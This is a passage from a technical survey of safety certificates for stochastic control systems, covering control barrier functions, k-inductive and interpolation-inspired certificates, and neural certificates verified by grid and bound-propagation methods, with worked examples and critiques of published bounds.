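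But the polynomial printed for this case doesn't meet the conditions. At a permitted starting state, with all four variables at zero, it equals 0.059, which is greater than γ. At the edge of the unsafe set, 2 metres from the centre, it should be at least 1 but is about 0.31. This may be a misprint, but readers can't recheck the bound from the published certificate.

For continuous inputs, Jagtap and colleagues propose a way to keep the joint search convex. They treat u as a separate variable and use SOS programming to prove

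B(x) + c − E[B(f(x, u, w))] ≥ u − λ(x),

where λ is the unknown policy. Setting u = λ(x) gives back the certificate condition, and the coefficients of B and λ never multiply each other. But the condition has to hold for every real u, and nothing can satisfy it. The left side is at most B(x) + c, because B is nonnegative, while the right side grows without limit as u grows.

Limiting u to the valve's range of 0 to 1 does not fix their example. On the initial set, B(x) + c is at most 0.017, so the inequality at u = 1 would require λ(x) to be at least 0.98, but the policy they report keeps the valve about half open there. Their bound of 0.9281 for the continuous valve therefore needs a separate proof. A suitable procedure, which they describe as a way to tighten bounds, is to insert the policy into the dynamics and search again for B alone.

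Control barrier certificates can also handle requirements about order, such as never visiting both of two regions. A run breaks this rule by reaching one region and then the other, in either order. Jagtap and colleagues compute a certificate and a policy for each leg of these two routes, multiply the bounds along each route, and add the two products.

None of these methods determines in advance whether a search will succeed. The survey *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2021) lists the existence of certificates among the field's open problems. Research on the joint search continues. *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (Mallik and Žikelić, 2026) computes polynomial certificates together with policies for systems whose transition probabilities depend on unknown parameters.

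### Correcting a policy's input as the system runs

A control barrier function moves part of this work from the design stage to the running system. It is a function h that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. In a deterministic continuous-time system, the controller must choose inputs that keep

dh/dt ≥ −h.

Then h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−t), so h can approach zero but never reach it, and the system is safe over an infinite horizon.

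This condition can act as a filter on any policy, including a neural network. At each moment, the filter replaces the policy's proposed input with the closest input that satisfies the inequality. For a robot that moves along a line with dx/dt = u towards a wall at x = 1, choosing h = 1 − x gives the condition u ≤ 1 − x. At x = 0.8, the filter leaves a proposed speed of 0.1 unchanged but reduces a speed of 2 to 0.2. When the input enters the dynamics linearly, finding the closest input is a small quadratic program, which an onboard computer can solve quickly.

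Clark (2020), in *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems*, extended the method to stochastic differential equations of the form

dx = (f(x) + g(x)u)dt + σ(x)dW,

where W is a Wiener process. The generator takes the place of the time derivative, so the filter must choose u such that Ah(x) ≥ −h(x). Clark called h a zero control barrier function and also defined a reciprocal version, which grows to infinity at the boundary. He noted two obstacles to the filter. With several safety constraints there may be no input that satisfies them all. The input may also have no immediate effect on h, as when h depends on a car's position but the controller sets its acceleration.

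### The probability-one guarantee and its correction

According to Clark's theorem for zero control barrier functions, a stochastic system that starts in the safe set and always satisfies Ah ≥ −h stays there forever with probability 1. Clark and two colleagues later showed that this is false in *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023), which lists five papers by other researchers that had relied on the guarantee.

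Their counterexample is Brownian motion with no control, dx = dW, with the safe set x ≥ 0 and h(x) = x. The average rate of change of h is zero, which is at least −x wherever x is positive, so the condition holds. The theorem would then imply that Brownian motion never becomes negative. But from x = 1 it reaches zero with a probability of about 32% within one time unit, about 92% within 100 units, and 100% eventually, so the infinite-horizon safety probability is 0 instead of 1.

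The error is in an induction. The proof fixes a small level θ and lists the times at which h crosses it, alternately down and up. It then shows that a simpler process stays below h from each crossing to the next. This covers all future time only if the crossing times go to infinity. But once Brownian motion touches a level, it crosses that level infinitely often in any interval immediately afterwards, however short. All the crossing times on the list therefore fall at the same instant, and the induction doesn't cover any later time.

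Clark's proof for reciprocal functions has the same gap, but there So and colleagues found a different proof and the theorem stands. It also yields a corrected condition for h. If μ is the drift of h and s is the strength of the noise in h, the system stays safe with probability 1 when

μ − s²/h ≥ −h²α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. For dx = u dt + dW and h = x, this requires an input of roughly 1/x near the boundary, or about 100 at x = 0.01. Wang, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Critical Control of Stochastic Systems using Stochastic Control Barrier Functions*, had already observed that inputs need to be unbounded at the boundary. A real motor or brake can't deliver them. The requirement disappears if the noise fades quickly enough near the boundary. When s is proportional to h, for example, the term s²/h shrinks to zero.

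Unbounded inputs alone are not enough to keep h above zero either. The ratio μ/s² considered by So and colleagues grows like a constant times h^(−p) as h approaches zero. If p is below 1 and the noise does not fade, h reaches zero with positive probability, even though the push away from the boundary becomes infinite. If p is above 1, or equals 1 with a constant of at least ½, h never reaches zero. In discrete time, even an unlimited input cannot guarantee that the state stays safe, because normally distributed noise can carry it across the boundary in a single step.

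Zero control barrier functions still give a finite-horizon guarantee. Suppose h is at most H in the safe set. Under Clark's condition, the average of eᵗh(x(t)) does not fall while the run is safe, and a run that reaches the boundary stops with h = 0. Only runs that are still safe at time T contribute to the final average, each with at most e^T H, so

P(the run stays safe up to time T) ≥ (h(x(0))/H)e^(−T).

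Santoyo and colleagues' bound gives the same result with B = 1 − h/H and α = β = 1. If the system starts at h = H/2, the bound guarantees a safety probability of only 0.18 over one time unit. Tightening the filter's condition to Ah ≥ −0.1h raises this to 0.45, but no such tightening can raise it above 0.5 from that starting point.

Nishimura and Hoshino (2022), in *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems With Quantitative Evaluation of Probability*, had taken a similar direction before the correction appeared. They proposed conditions for safety with probability 1, as well as a zero control barrier function that bounds the probability of staying in the safe set.

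## k-inductive and interpolation-inspired certificates, 2021 to 2025

When the search finds no useful certificate for a fixed closed loop, the usual remedy is a larger template, such as polynomials of a higher degree, which requires more computation. Since 2021, researchers have instead kept the template small and changed the conditions a certificate must satisfy. Their methods come from program verification, where engineers had long dealt with true properties that the standard proof could not establish.

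### When a true property is not inductive

Suppose a program variable starts at 1 and cycles through 1, 2 and 3. The program also has instructions that would take 5 to 6 and 6 to 7, but nothing leads to 5, so these values never occur. The variable never equals 7, but ordinary induction can't prove it. Induction has to show that whenever the current value isn't 7, the next one isn't either, and this fails at 6. The property is true but not inductive, because the proof step has to cover values that the program never reaches.

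In k-induction, the proof step may assume that the property held at the last k steps instead of only the last one, but the proof must also check the first k steps directly. With k = 3, a counterexample to the proof step would be three values other than 7 followed by 7. The last two of the three would have to be 5 and 6, and no value can come before 5, so there is no counterexample. The program's first three values are 1, 2 and 3, none of which is 7, so the proof is complete. *Checking safety properties using induction and a SAT-solver* (Sheeran, Singh and Staalmarck, 2000) developed induction methods of this kind for hardware designs, using a program that solves logical formulas to do the checking.

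k-induction can still fail to prove a true property if there are loops among the unreachable values. If the program could also stay at 5 for any number of steps, the sequence 5, 5, …, 5, 6, 7 would be a counterexample for every k. Engineers avoid this by considering only runs that never repeat a state. With this restriction, k-induction can prove every true property of a finite system for some k, but this isn't guaranteed for systems with real-valued states.

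Another way to fix the proof is to replace the property with a stronger one that is inductive. "The value is at most 3" implies that it isn't 7, and if it holds now, it holds at the next step. Interpolation is a method for finding such statements. It starts with two statements that contradict each other, for example "the value started at 1 and took one step" and "one more step gives 7". Craig's interpolation theorem guarantees a statement that follows from the first, contradicts the second, and mentions only what they share, here the value after one step. "The value is at most 3" is such a statement. Repeating the procedure gives a chain of statements, each covering the states that the system can reach after one more step.

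### k-inductive certificates

A standard barrier certificate is a proof by ordinary induction, since its condition must hold over every single step. *t-Barrier Certificates* extended k-induction to deterministic systems in continuous time, and *Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems via k-Inductive Barrier Certificates* (Anand, Murali and colleagues, 2021) extended it to deterministic systems in discrete time. In the form used in *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* (Wooding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the certificate B is at most 0 on the initial set and greater than (k − 1)ε on the unsafe set. B may rise by at most ε in one step and may not rise at all over k steps. Along any run, B is therefore at most 0 at every k-th step and at most (k − 1)ε in between, so the system is safe over an infinite horizon.

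The stochastic version puts averages in place of the values of B. Anand, Murali and colleagues (2022), in *k-Inductive Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Systems*, require a nonnegative function B and constants λ₀ and c such that

- B(x) ≤ λ₀ for every x in the initial set;
- B(x) ≥ 1 for every x in the unsafe set;
- E[B(x(t+1)) | x(t) = x] ≤ B(x) + c for every state x;
- E[B(x(t+k)) | x(t) = x] ≤ B(x) for every state x.

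The third condition, the c-martingale condition, gives only a finite-horizon bound on its own. The fourth stops the growth from adding up, and together the four give an infinite-horizon bound:

P(the run is safe at every step) ≥ 1 − kλ₀ − k(k − 1)c/2.

The proof splits a run into k interleaved runs.

1. For k = 3, the interleaved runs consist of steps 0, 3, 6, …, steps 1, 4, 7, … and steps 2, 5, 8, …. In general, interleaved run j consists of steps j, j + k, j + 2k and so on, for j = 0, 1, …, k − 1.
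2. Along each interleaved run, B is a nonnegative supermartingale, by the fourth condition.
3. Interleaved run j starts after j ordinary steps, each of which adds at most c to the average of B. Its average starting value is therefore at most λ₀ + jc.
4. By Ville's inequality, the probability that B ever reaches 1 along interleaved run j is at most λ₀ + jc.
5. A run that enters the unsafe set does so at a step that belongs to one of the interleaved runs. The failure probability is therefore at most the sum of the k bounds, kλ₀ + c(0 + 1 + … + (k − 1)) = kλ₀ + k(k − 1)c/2.

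With k = 1 and c = 0, this is the standard certificate and its bound. A larger k makes the conditions easier to meet, but it also multiplies λ₀. With λ₀ = 0.02 and k = 10, the bound can't exceed 0.8, even with c = 0.

Anand and colleagues illustrate the gain on a system with seven states, each labelled with a number. A run starts at 0.2 and moves to 0.3 or 0.5 with equal probability. From 0.3 it stays or moves to 0.5 with equal probability. From 0.5 it moves to 0 with probability 0.5, to 0.1 with probability 0.49, and to the unsafe state 10 with probability 0.01. A run that reaches 0 or 0.1 stays there forever, so the true infinite-horizon safety probability is 0.99.

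No linear function B(x) = ax + b works here as a standard certificate. From 0.2 the next state averages 0.4, so the expected value of B avoids increasing only if a is zero or negative. But then B is no larger at the unsafe state 10 than at the start, so the bound is zero.

Starting from 0.2, the average state rises to 0.4 after one step, then falls to 0.2745 after two and 0.19675 after three, which is below its starting value. Anand and colleagues use B(x) = 0.1x + 0.01 with k = 3, λ₀ = 0.05 and c = 0.02, which proves that the system is safe with probability at least 1 − 0.15 − 0.06 = 0.79. Their choice is needlessly cautious, because B(x) = 0.1x meets the same conditions with λ₀ = 0.02 and raises the bound to 0.88.

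### When k-induction helps

A k-inductive certificate can always be turned into a standard one. Define

D(x) = B(x) + E[B(x(1))] + … + E[B(x(k−1))],

where all the averages are for a run that starts at x. One step later, every term has moved along by one place, so the first term has dropped out and E[B(x(k))] has joined the sum. The average change in D is therefore E[B(x(k))] − B(x), which the fourth condition keeps at or below zero. D is at least 1 on the unsafe set because B is. On the initial set it is at most λ₀ + (λ₀ + c) + … + (λ₀ + (k − 1)c), the same sum as in the proof above. D is thus a standard certificate with at least as good a bound. In the seven-state example, D(0.2) = 0.1 × (0.2 + 0.4 + 0.2745) ≈ 0.0875, which raises the bound from 0.88 to 0.912.

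So a standard certificate can prove anything that k-induction can, but with a more complicated function. A similar result holds in the deterministic case, where *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) proves that a k-inductive certificate exists exactly when the system is safe, including for k = 1. The benefit of k-induction is that B may be simple where D is not.

Even this benefit disappears for linear systems with additive noise and polynomial templates. Averaging a degree-six polynomial over the next state then gives a polynomial in the current state of degree at most six, so D belongs to the same template as B.

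This casts doubt on the main safety experiment of Anand and colleagues, on an electrical circuit with linear dynamics. The current starts between 0 and 0.5 amperes, and 1 ampere or more is unsafe. Their search for a standard certificate of degree 6 found nothing useful, but a 2-inductive certificate of the same degree, with λ₀ = 0.029 and c = 0.0001, gave an infinite-horizon bound of 0.9419. If that certificate is valid, then D is a standard certificate of degree 6 with the same bound, so the template was large enough and the standard search must have failed for numerical reasons.

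The theorem behind the infinite-horizon claim also assumes that the state never leaves the state set, in which the voltage lies between −4 and 4 volts. But from 0.5 amperes and 4 volts, the circuit's equations give an average next voltage of 4.5 volts. The bound can therefore cover the circuit only until it leaves the set. Anand and colleagues also state that the c-martingale condition alone, with the same constants, would guarantee a safety probability of 0.9419 for 4,564.5 seconds. The formula 1 − (γ + cN) falls to that value after 291 steps of half a second, or about 145 seconds.

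They also extend the method to reaching a target. In one test, a room starts between 23 and 24 °C and should cool to 22 °C or less without first heating up to about 44 °C. A standard quadratic certificate proved a probability of 0.76, and a 2-inductive one proved 0.89. These dynamics are linear too, and the printed 2-inductive function,

B(x) = 1.1837 − 0.1196x + 0.003x²,

already decreases on average at every single step above 22 °C. With 0.0084 added to keep it nonnegative, it is at most 0.0497 on the initial set. Under the standard conditions it therefore proves about 0.95, more than either published bound. The low figure of 0.76 came from the search or its settings, and not from a limit of standard certificates.

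For nonlinear systems, k-induction can make a real difference, but it also takes more computation. Anand and colleagues recommend raising k before raising the certificate's degree, because the computation grows only linearly with k. That growth rate holds for linear dynamics, but with quadratic dynamics, each further step doubles the degree of the polynomial in the k-step condition. With k = 3, a certificate B of degree 4 leads to a polynomial of degree 32, which the SOS solver must prove nonnegative even though B itself has few coefficients.

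### Sets of functions

Interpolation suggests a different change, which is to use several simple functions instead of one. Oumer, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Verification of Discrete-Time Systems via Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates*, introduced the idea for deterministic systems. Their certificate is a list of functions B₀, B₁, …, B_ℓ with these properties:

- B₀ is at most 0 on the initial set;
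- every Bᵢ is positive on the unsafe set;
- if Bᵢ(x) ≤ 0 at a safe state x, then Bᵢ₊₁ is at most 0 at the next state, for each i below ℓ;
- if B_ℓ(x) ≤ 0 at a safe state x, then B_ℓ is at most 0 at the next state as well.

The states where Bᵢ ≤ 0 include every state a run can reach in exactly i steps, and B_ℓ covers all later steps. In a finite system, interpolation can continue until the chain of statements covers every reachable state. This may never happen in a system with infinitely many states, so the last function must be inductive by itself.

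Their example is the noise-free system x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) with state set [0, 3], initial set [2, 2.3] and unsafe set [1.6, 1.9]. The first step jumps over the unsafe set, so the system is safe, but no linear function is a standard certificate. A linear certificate would have to be at most 0 at 2 and positive at 1.9, so it would slope downwards and also be positive at 1. But the system moves from 2 to 1 in one step, so a standard certificate must be at most 0 there too.

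Two linear functions are enough. Take

B₀(x) = 1.95 − x and B₁(x) = x − 1.55.

B₀ is at most 0 from 1.95 upwards, which is above the unsafe set and includes the initial set, and B₁ is at most 0 up to 1.55, which is below the unsafe set. Both are positive on the unsafe set. Any state from 1.95 to 3 moves to a state between 0.975 and 1.5, where B₁ is negative, and any state up to 1.55 moves to 0.775 or less. All the conditions hold, so the system is safe over an infinite horizon.

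Oumer and colleagues first search for a single function, the standard certificate, and add another only when the search fails. *Interpolation-Inspired Closure Certificates* (Oumer, Murali and Zamani, 2026) applies the idea to closure certificates, which are functions of pairs of states and can prove properties besides safety.

In their 2025 work, Oumer and colleagues extended sets of functions to stochastic systems. The if-then conditions have to become inequalities between averages, and the functions have to be nonnegative. Conditions of this kind can take the following form, where α ≥ 0 is an allowance for each change from one function to the next:

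- B₀(x) ≤ γ for every x in the initial set;
- Bᵢ(x) ≥ 1 for every x in the unsafe set and every i;
- E[Bᵢ₊₁(f(x, w))] ≤ Bᵢ(x) + α for every safe x and each i below ℓ;
- E[B_ℓ(f(x, w))] ≤ B_ℓ(x) for every safe x.

The proof uses a process whose value at step i of a run is B_i at the current state for i < ℓ, and B_ℓ at the current state from step ℓ onwards, plus α for each change of function still to come. The process stops when the run enters the unsafe set, where its value is at least 1. It is a nonnegative supermartingale that starts at no more than γ + ℓα, so by Ville's inequality the probability of staying safe over an infinite horizon is at least 1 − γ − ℓα.

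If α is zero, the minimum of B₀(x), …, B_ℓ(x) is itself a standard certificate. Its average at the next step can't exceed the average of any single Bᵢ₊₁, which is at most Bᵢ(x), or the average of the last function, B_ℓ, which is at most B_ℓ(x). Searching for a set of polynomials therefore amounts to searching for a standard certificate that is a minimum of polynomials. Such a minimum can have sharp corners that no low-degree polynomial can reproduce, so sets of functions can help even when the system is linear, where k-induction alone adds nothing.

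The last function still has to satisfy the supermartingale condition at every step. Oumer and colleagues therefore combine sets of functions with k-induction, and work out two such combinations. In the simplest kind of combination, the last function may grow by c per step as long as it does not grow over k steps. If α is zero and the conditions hold at every state, the safety probability is at least

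1 − kγ − k(k − 1)c/2.

The interleaving argument proves this too. One interleaved run contains steps 0 to ℓ and then every k-th step after ℓ, and its starting value is at most γ. The other k − 1 runs start at steps ℓ + 1 to ℓ + k − 1, where the average of B_ℓ is at most γ + c, γ + 2c and so on.

### The halving system with noise

With normal noise added, the example becomes the system on which standard polynomial certificates did so badly:

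x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + 0.05w(t).

The three sets stay the same. The table compares those standard certificates with the combined ones that Oumer and colleagues found. All its bounds are for the stopped process over an infinite horizon.

| Certificate | Degree | Safety probability is at least |
|---|---|---|
| One function, standard conditions | 3 | 0.006 |
| One function, standard conditions | 6 | 0.108 |
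| One function, standard conditions | 10 | 0.389 |
| Several functions with k-induction | 3 | 0.395 |
| Several functions with k-induction, improved | 3 | 0.495 |

A few cubics in one variable, with four coefficients each, achieve more than a single polynomial of degree 10, which has eleven. Because the system is linear, k-induction alone can't account for the improvement, which must come from using several functions.

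Even the best of these bounds is far from the true probability. From the least favourable start, 2.3, the mean state after one step is nine standard deviations below the unsafe set, and a normal variable exceeds its mean by at least that much with a probability of about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁹. From a start at 2, the distance is twelve standard deviations. After two steps, the mean state is at most 0.575, which is more than 18 standard deviations below the unsafe set. Later, the state fluctuates around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.058, so the unsafe set is more than 27 standard deviations away.

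A run near zero also soon drops below zero and leaves the state set. Under the stopped process it is treated as safe from then on, so its failure probability is about 10⁻¹⁹. The real system continues and will eventually enter the unsafe set, typically after more than 10¹⁶⁰ steps.

This direct calculation also helps check the published bounds, because the freezing rule causes a difficulty. From the state in [0, 3] where the last function is smallest, a run either freezes, which leaves the value unchanged, or moves to another state in the set, where the value is at least as large. The average therefore grows unless the function has the same value everywhere the noise can carry the state, which is all of [0, 3]. Only constant functions meet the condition with the freezing rule included, and they prove nothing. The published polynomials must therefore rely on averages over the system's actual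 next state, including states below zero. That is valid if the function is nonnegative there too, but no cubic is nonnegative on the whole line. The bounds in the table are still true, because the actual safety probability is much higher.

Dropping one condition gives a much better bound. Most of the difficulty comes from the narrow gap between the initial set and the unsafe set. The proof for sets of functions doesn't need B₀ to be at least 1 on the unsafe set, because no run starts there. Without that condition, B₀ can be the average of B₁ after one step, and only B₁ has to be at least 1 on the unsafe set.

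The function B₁(x) = (x/1.6)⁴ is nonnegative on the whole line. If the system starts at 2.3, the average of B₁ is 0.270 after the first step and grows by at most 0.0000035 per step after that. The safety probability over 1,000 steps is therefore at least 0.726. With the tenth power instead of the fourth, the average after the first step is 0.040 and the growth is negligible, so the safety probability over a million steps is at least 0.959. These are finite-horizon bounds, but they hold for the real system, without restricting it to a state set or freezing it.

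### Degree and computing time

A larger study by Oumer and colleagues shows that lowering a certificate's degree may not reduce the work of finding it. For a system with four state variables, a combined certificate of degree 5 and an interpolation-inspired certificate of degree 6, without k-induction, both proved an infinite-horizon safety probability of 0.9997 for the stopped process. A polynomial in four variables has 126 coefficients at degree 5 and 210 at degree 6, but the search for the combined certificate took 1,739 seconds, more than eight times the 207 seconds needed for the degree-6 certificate.

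## Neural certificates for neural controllers, 2022 to 2026

A sum-of-squares search needs a polynomial closed loop, but the loop is rarely polynomial when the controller is a neural network. In the most common kind of network, each unit computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs max(0, z). This function, called ReLU, isn't a polynomial because it has a corner at zero. Other networks use smooth functions such as the hyperbolic tangent, which aren't polynomials either.

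A ReLU network is linear on each of many pieces of the state space. An engineer could in principle write a separate SOS condition for each piece, but a single layer of 128 units can cut a two-dimensional state space into 8,257 pieces, and each further layer cuts these again. Mazouz and colleagues avoided treating each piece separately for closed loops that a network describes. They divided the safe set into regions, enclosed the network between two linear functions in each region, and searched for a polynomial B that meets the condition for every value between those functions.

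Other researchers made the certificate a neural network as well. A network can represent functions that no low-degree polynomial can, but convex solvers can't find its weights, so researchers have to train it and then prove that it meets the conditions. *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2021) did this for two stochastic control tasks. Its certificates prove that a run reaches a target region with probability 1, but they don't limit what happens on the way.

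### Reach-avoid certificates

Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, added the unsafe set. Their certificate C proves that a run reaches the target, without first entering the unsafe set, with at least a required probability ρ. For some fixed ε > 0, it must satisfy

- C(x) ≥ 0 for every state x;
- C(x) ≤ 1 for every x in the initial set;
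- C(x) ≥ 1/(1 − ρ) for every x in the unsafe set;
- E[C(x(t+1)) | x(t) = x] ≤ C(x) − ε for every x outside the target where C(x) is below 1/(1 − ρ).

Multiplying C by 1 − ρ gives a standard barrier certificate with γ = 1 − ρ, except that the scaled function must fall by a fixed amount, and this requirement applies only until the run reaches the target. The proof uses both differences.

1. Follow C along a run until the run enters the target or C reaches 1/(1 − ρ). In the first case set the value to zero from then on, and in the second freeze it at 1/(1 − ρ).
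2. The result is a nonnegative supermartingale that starts at 1 or less. By Ville's inequality, it reaches 1/(1 − ρ) with probability at most 1 − ρ.
3. Every step before the stop lowers the average by at least ε. The average starts at 1 or less and can't become negative, so the run takes at most 1/ε steps on average and stops with probability 1.
4. With probability at least ρ, it therefore stops in the target without having entered the unsafe set.

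In the running example x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + 0.1w(t), suppose runs start at |x| ≤ 0.5, the target is |x| ≤ 0.4 and the unsafe set is |x| ≥ 1. The function C(x) = 4x² is at most 1 on the initial set and at least 4 on the unsafe set, so ρ = 0.75. Its average change per step is 0.04 − 0.76x², which is at most −0.0816 outside the target. A run therefore reaches the target safely with probability at least 0.75 and stops after at most about 12 steps on average. Using C(x) = 16x⁴ instead raises ρ to 0.9375, but the smallest average decrease outside the target is then only about 0.0116, so the bound on the average number of steps rises to 86.

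These are infinite-horizon bounds, although the infinite-horizon safety probability of the same system is zero. Both can hold because the reach-avoid guarantee covers a run only until it first enters the target, and the run may become unsafe afterwards.

The theorem also assumes that the dynamics never take the state out of the state set, but the printed equations of one of Žikelić and colleagues' test systems don't ensure this. Its state set is the square from −1.5 to 1.5 in both coordinates, and from (1.3, −0.1) a full push to the right moves the first coordinate to about 1.75. A sensible policy wouldn't push that way, but a complete proof has to show that the learned policy never takes the state out of the set.

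### The learner-verifier loop

Žikelić and colleagues train the policy and the certificate together, as two networks. Training alternates between a learner, which adjusts the weights, and a verifier, which looks for states where the certificate's conditions fail. Jagtap and colleagues used the same counterexample-guided structure for polynomials.

1. Train a first policy by ordinary reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 in the target and −1 in the unsafe set.
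2. Lay a grid over the state set. The grid points in the initial set, in the unsafe set and outside the target are the first training samples.
3. Train both networks to reduce the violations at these samples. At an unsafe sample, for instance, the penalty is the amount by which C falls short of 1/(1 − ρ). To estimate the expected next value, the learner averages C over several random noise values.
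4. Check the conditions on every cell of the grid. If they all hold, stop with a proof.
5. Otherwise add the states where a check failed to the samples, refine the grid, and return to step 3.

The loop returns "Unknown" if it hasn't found a proof by a time limit. The same loop can test a finished policy if the policy's weights are fixed and only C is trained.

Errors in the random averages in step 3 don't affect the proof, because the verifier doesn't use them. It divides the range of the noise into small cells, finds an upper bound on C at the next state for each cell, and adds up these bounds, weighted by the probability of each cell. The sum is never below the true average. This method works for bounded noise, and for unbounded noise whose components are independent.

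Step 1 matters because training two networks at once is unstable. Žikelić and colleagues found that the loop fails on some tasks when the initial policy is poor.

### From grid points to whole cells

The verifier can evaluate the expectation condition at only finitely many of the infinitely many states in a set. To cover the states in between, it uses Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a function can change. L_C, L_f and L_π denote Lipschitz constants of the certificate, the dynamics and the policy, and the distance between two states is the sum of the absolute differences between their coordinates.

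Take a grid point y and any state x within distance τ of it.

- The inputs π(x) and π(y) differ by at most L_π τ, so state and input together differ by at most (1 + L_π)τ.
- For the same noise value, the two next states differ by at most L_f(1 + L_π)τ, so the values of C there differ by at most L_C L_f(1 + L_π)τ. The same limit holds for the averages over the noise.
- The current values C(x) and C(y) differ by at most L_C τ.

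Adding the last two limits shows that the expected decrease at x is smaller than the decrease at y by at most τK, where

K = L_C(L_f(L_π + 1) + 1).

If C falls by more than τK on average at every grid point, it falls on average everywhere. Without this margin, a check at sampled states could give at best a statistical guarantee.

In the running example, the dynamics before substituting the policy u = −0.1x are x + u + 0.1w, so L_f = 1 and L_π = 0.1. Capping C(x) = 4x² at 4 leaves the conditions intact and makes L_C = 8, so K = 8 × 2.1 = 16.8. The smallest decrease is 0.0816, so τ must be below 0.0049, and about 124 grid points cover the safe states outside the target. Using C(x) = 16x⁴, capped at 16, raises the proven probability from 0.75 to 0.9375, but K rises to 134.4 and the smallest decrease falls to 0.0116, so the grid needs about 6,900 points.

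K is larger than it needs to be. The policy pulls the state back, so the distance between two neighbouring states is multiplied by 0.9. The formula adds the effect of the policy instead of subtracting it, which gives a factor of 1.1. The Lipschitz constant used for each network is also too large. Computing the exact constant is intractable, so the verifier multiplies upper bounds for the individual layers. For example, the small network max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1) has a slope of at most 1. Its first layer copies the input twice, which gives a bound of 2, and its second layer has a bound of 1, so the product is 2. In deeper networks, these overestimates multiply.

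The number of cells grows even faster. In d dimensions, a box-shaped cell whose states all lie within distance τ of its centre can have sides at most 2τ/d long. A state set with sides of length 2 then needs (d/τ)ᵈ cells. For τ = 0.01, this gives the following numbers.

| State variables | Cells | Time at a million checks per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | under a second |
| 2 | 40,000 | under a second |
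| 3 | 27 million | 27 seconds |
| 4 | 25.6 billion | 7 hours |
| 6 | 4.7 × 10¹⁶ | about 1,500 years |

Žikelić and colleagues penalize large Lipschitz constants when training the networks, so that the verifier can use a coarser grid.

### Bound propagation

A verifier can calculate separate limits for each cell instead of a single slope limit for the whole state set. Interval bound propagation starts with the range of each state variable in the cell and computes the possible range of every unit, layer by layer, up to the output. In the earlier example, the network is max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1). On the cell from 0.4 to 0.6, the first term lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and the second is 0, so the output range of 0.4 to 0.6 is exact. On the cell from 0 to 2, the terms range from 0 to 2 and from 0 to 1, which gives an output range of −1 to 2. The true range is 0 to 1, but the method computes a wider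 one because it treats the two terms as independent, although both depend on x.

This matters for the expectation condition, which compares C at two related states. Suppose C(x) = x and the next state is 0.9x, without noise. On the cell from 0.5 to 0.6, C always decreases, by 0.1x. But interval bounds place its current value between 0.5 and 0.6 and its next value between 0.45 and 0.54, so they can't rule out a rise of 0.04.

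Linear bounds avoid much of this loss. The CROWN method works backwards through the network to find two linear functions of x that enclose its output over the cell. Subtracting two linear functions cancels the part they share, which gives exactly −0.1x in the example above. Mathiesen and colleagues built their verifier on such bounds. They also divide the noise into cells and use each one's probability and average noise value to average the linear functions over the noise exactly. Finding the largest expected growth then takes one small linear program per cell.

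Verifiers limit the number of cells with branch and bound, which refines only the cells that could still affect the result. For example, to find the smallest value of B on the unsafe set, the verifier splits each cell in half along the coordinate that adds most to the uncertainty. If the lower bound in one cell is above the upper bound in another, the first cell can't contain the minimum, and the verifier drops it. In the worst case the number of cells still grows exponentially with the dimension, but the verifier can often drop large parts of the state set early.

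Exact methods avoid these losses by encoding the whole network as a logical formula or a mixed-integer program. According to Mathiesen and colleagues, these methods were limited at the time to networks with two or three hidden layers of 20 to 30 units.

### The experiments of 2022

Mathiesen and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers of 128 units as certificates for three systems, all with normal noise and a horizon of 10 steps. Training already uses bounds, penalizing the worst value that the conditions could take in a small box around each sampled state. Larger boxes produce flatter certificates, which lowers the growth constant c but raises γ. For comparison, they computed SOS certificates of degree up to 15. The table gives the lower bounds on the finite-horizon safety probability.

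| System | State variables | Best SOS certificate | Neural certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear population model | 2 | 0.99976 (degree 15) | 0.99997 |
| Polynomial system | 2 | 0.681 (degree 13) | 0.992 |
| Car with fixed steering | 3 | 0 or no result | 0.870 |

For the linear system, the sum-of-squares (SOS) solver took minutes, while training and verifying the network took a few hours. None of the three systems has a neural policy, so the experiments test neural certificates but not neural controllers. The bounds hold only until the run leaves the state set, because Mathiesen and colleagues set the barrier function B to zero outside that set.

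The result for the car looks better than the SOS result but is still far from the true safety probability, which is 1. The car starts at (−0.95, 0), faces along the second axis and moves 0.1 per step. The nearest unsafe position is 0.95 to its left. Since the noise affects only the heading, the first step goes straight ahead, and the other nine can carry the car at most 0.9 to the left. It therefore can't reach the unsafe set in 10 steps.

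Mazouz and colleagues used the opposite combination, polynomial certificates of degree 4 for closed loops modelled by neural networks. They trained these networks on data from simulated systems running under a controller, so each network models the dynamics and the controller together. The table lists some of the results with linear bounds. The last column gives the lower bound with input corrections computed by linear programming.

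| System | State variables | Hidden layers × units | Safety at least | Time | With corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 1 × 64 | 0.995 | 5 seconds | not needed |
| Pendulum | 2 | 5 × 64 | 0.492 | 6 minutes | 0.951 |
| Cart with pole | 4 | 1 × 128 | 0.599 | 225 minutes | 0.985 |
| Wheeled robot | 4 | 2 × 256 | 0.384 | 401 minutes | 0.951 |
| Wheeled robot | 5 | 1 × 512 | 0 | 171 minutes | 0.951 |
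| Two-link pendulum | 6 | 1 × 512 | 0.088 | 26 minutes | 0.951 |

Here, adding layers lowers the bound more than widening them does. Using five layers of 64 units reduced the bound for the pendulum from 0.995 to 0.492, even with 16 times as many regions, because the linear bounds loosen with each layer.

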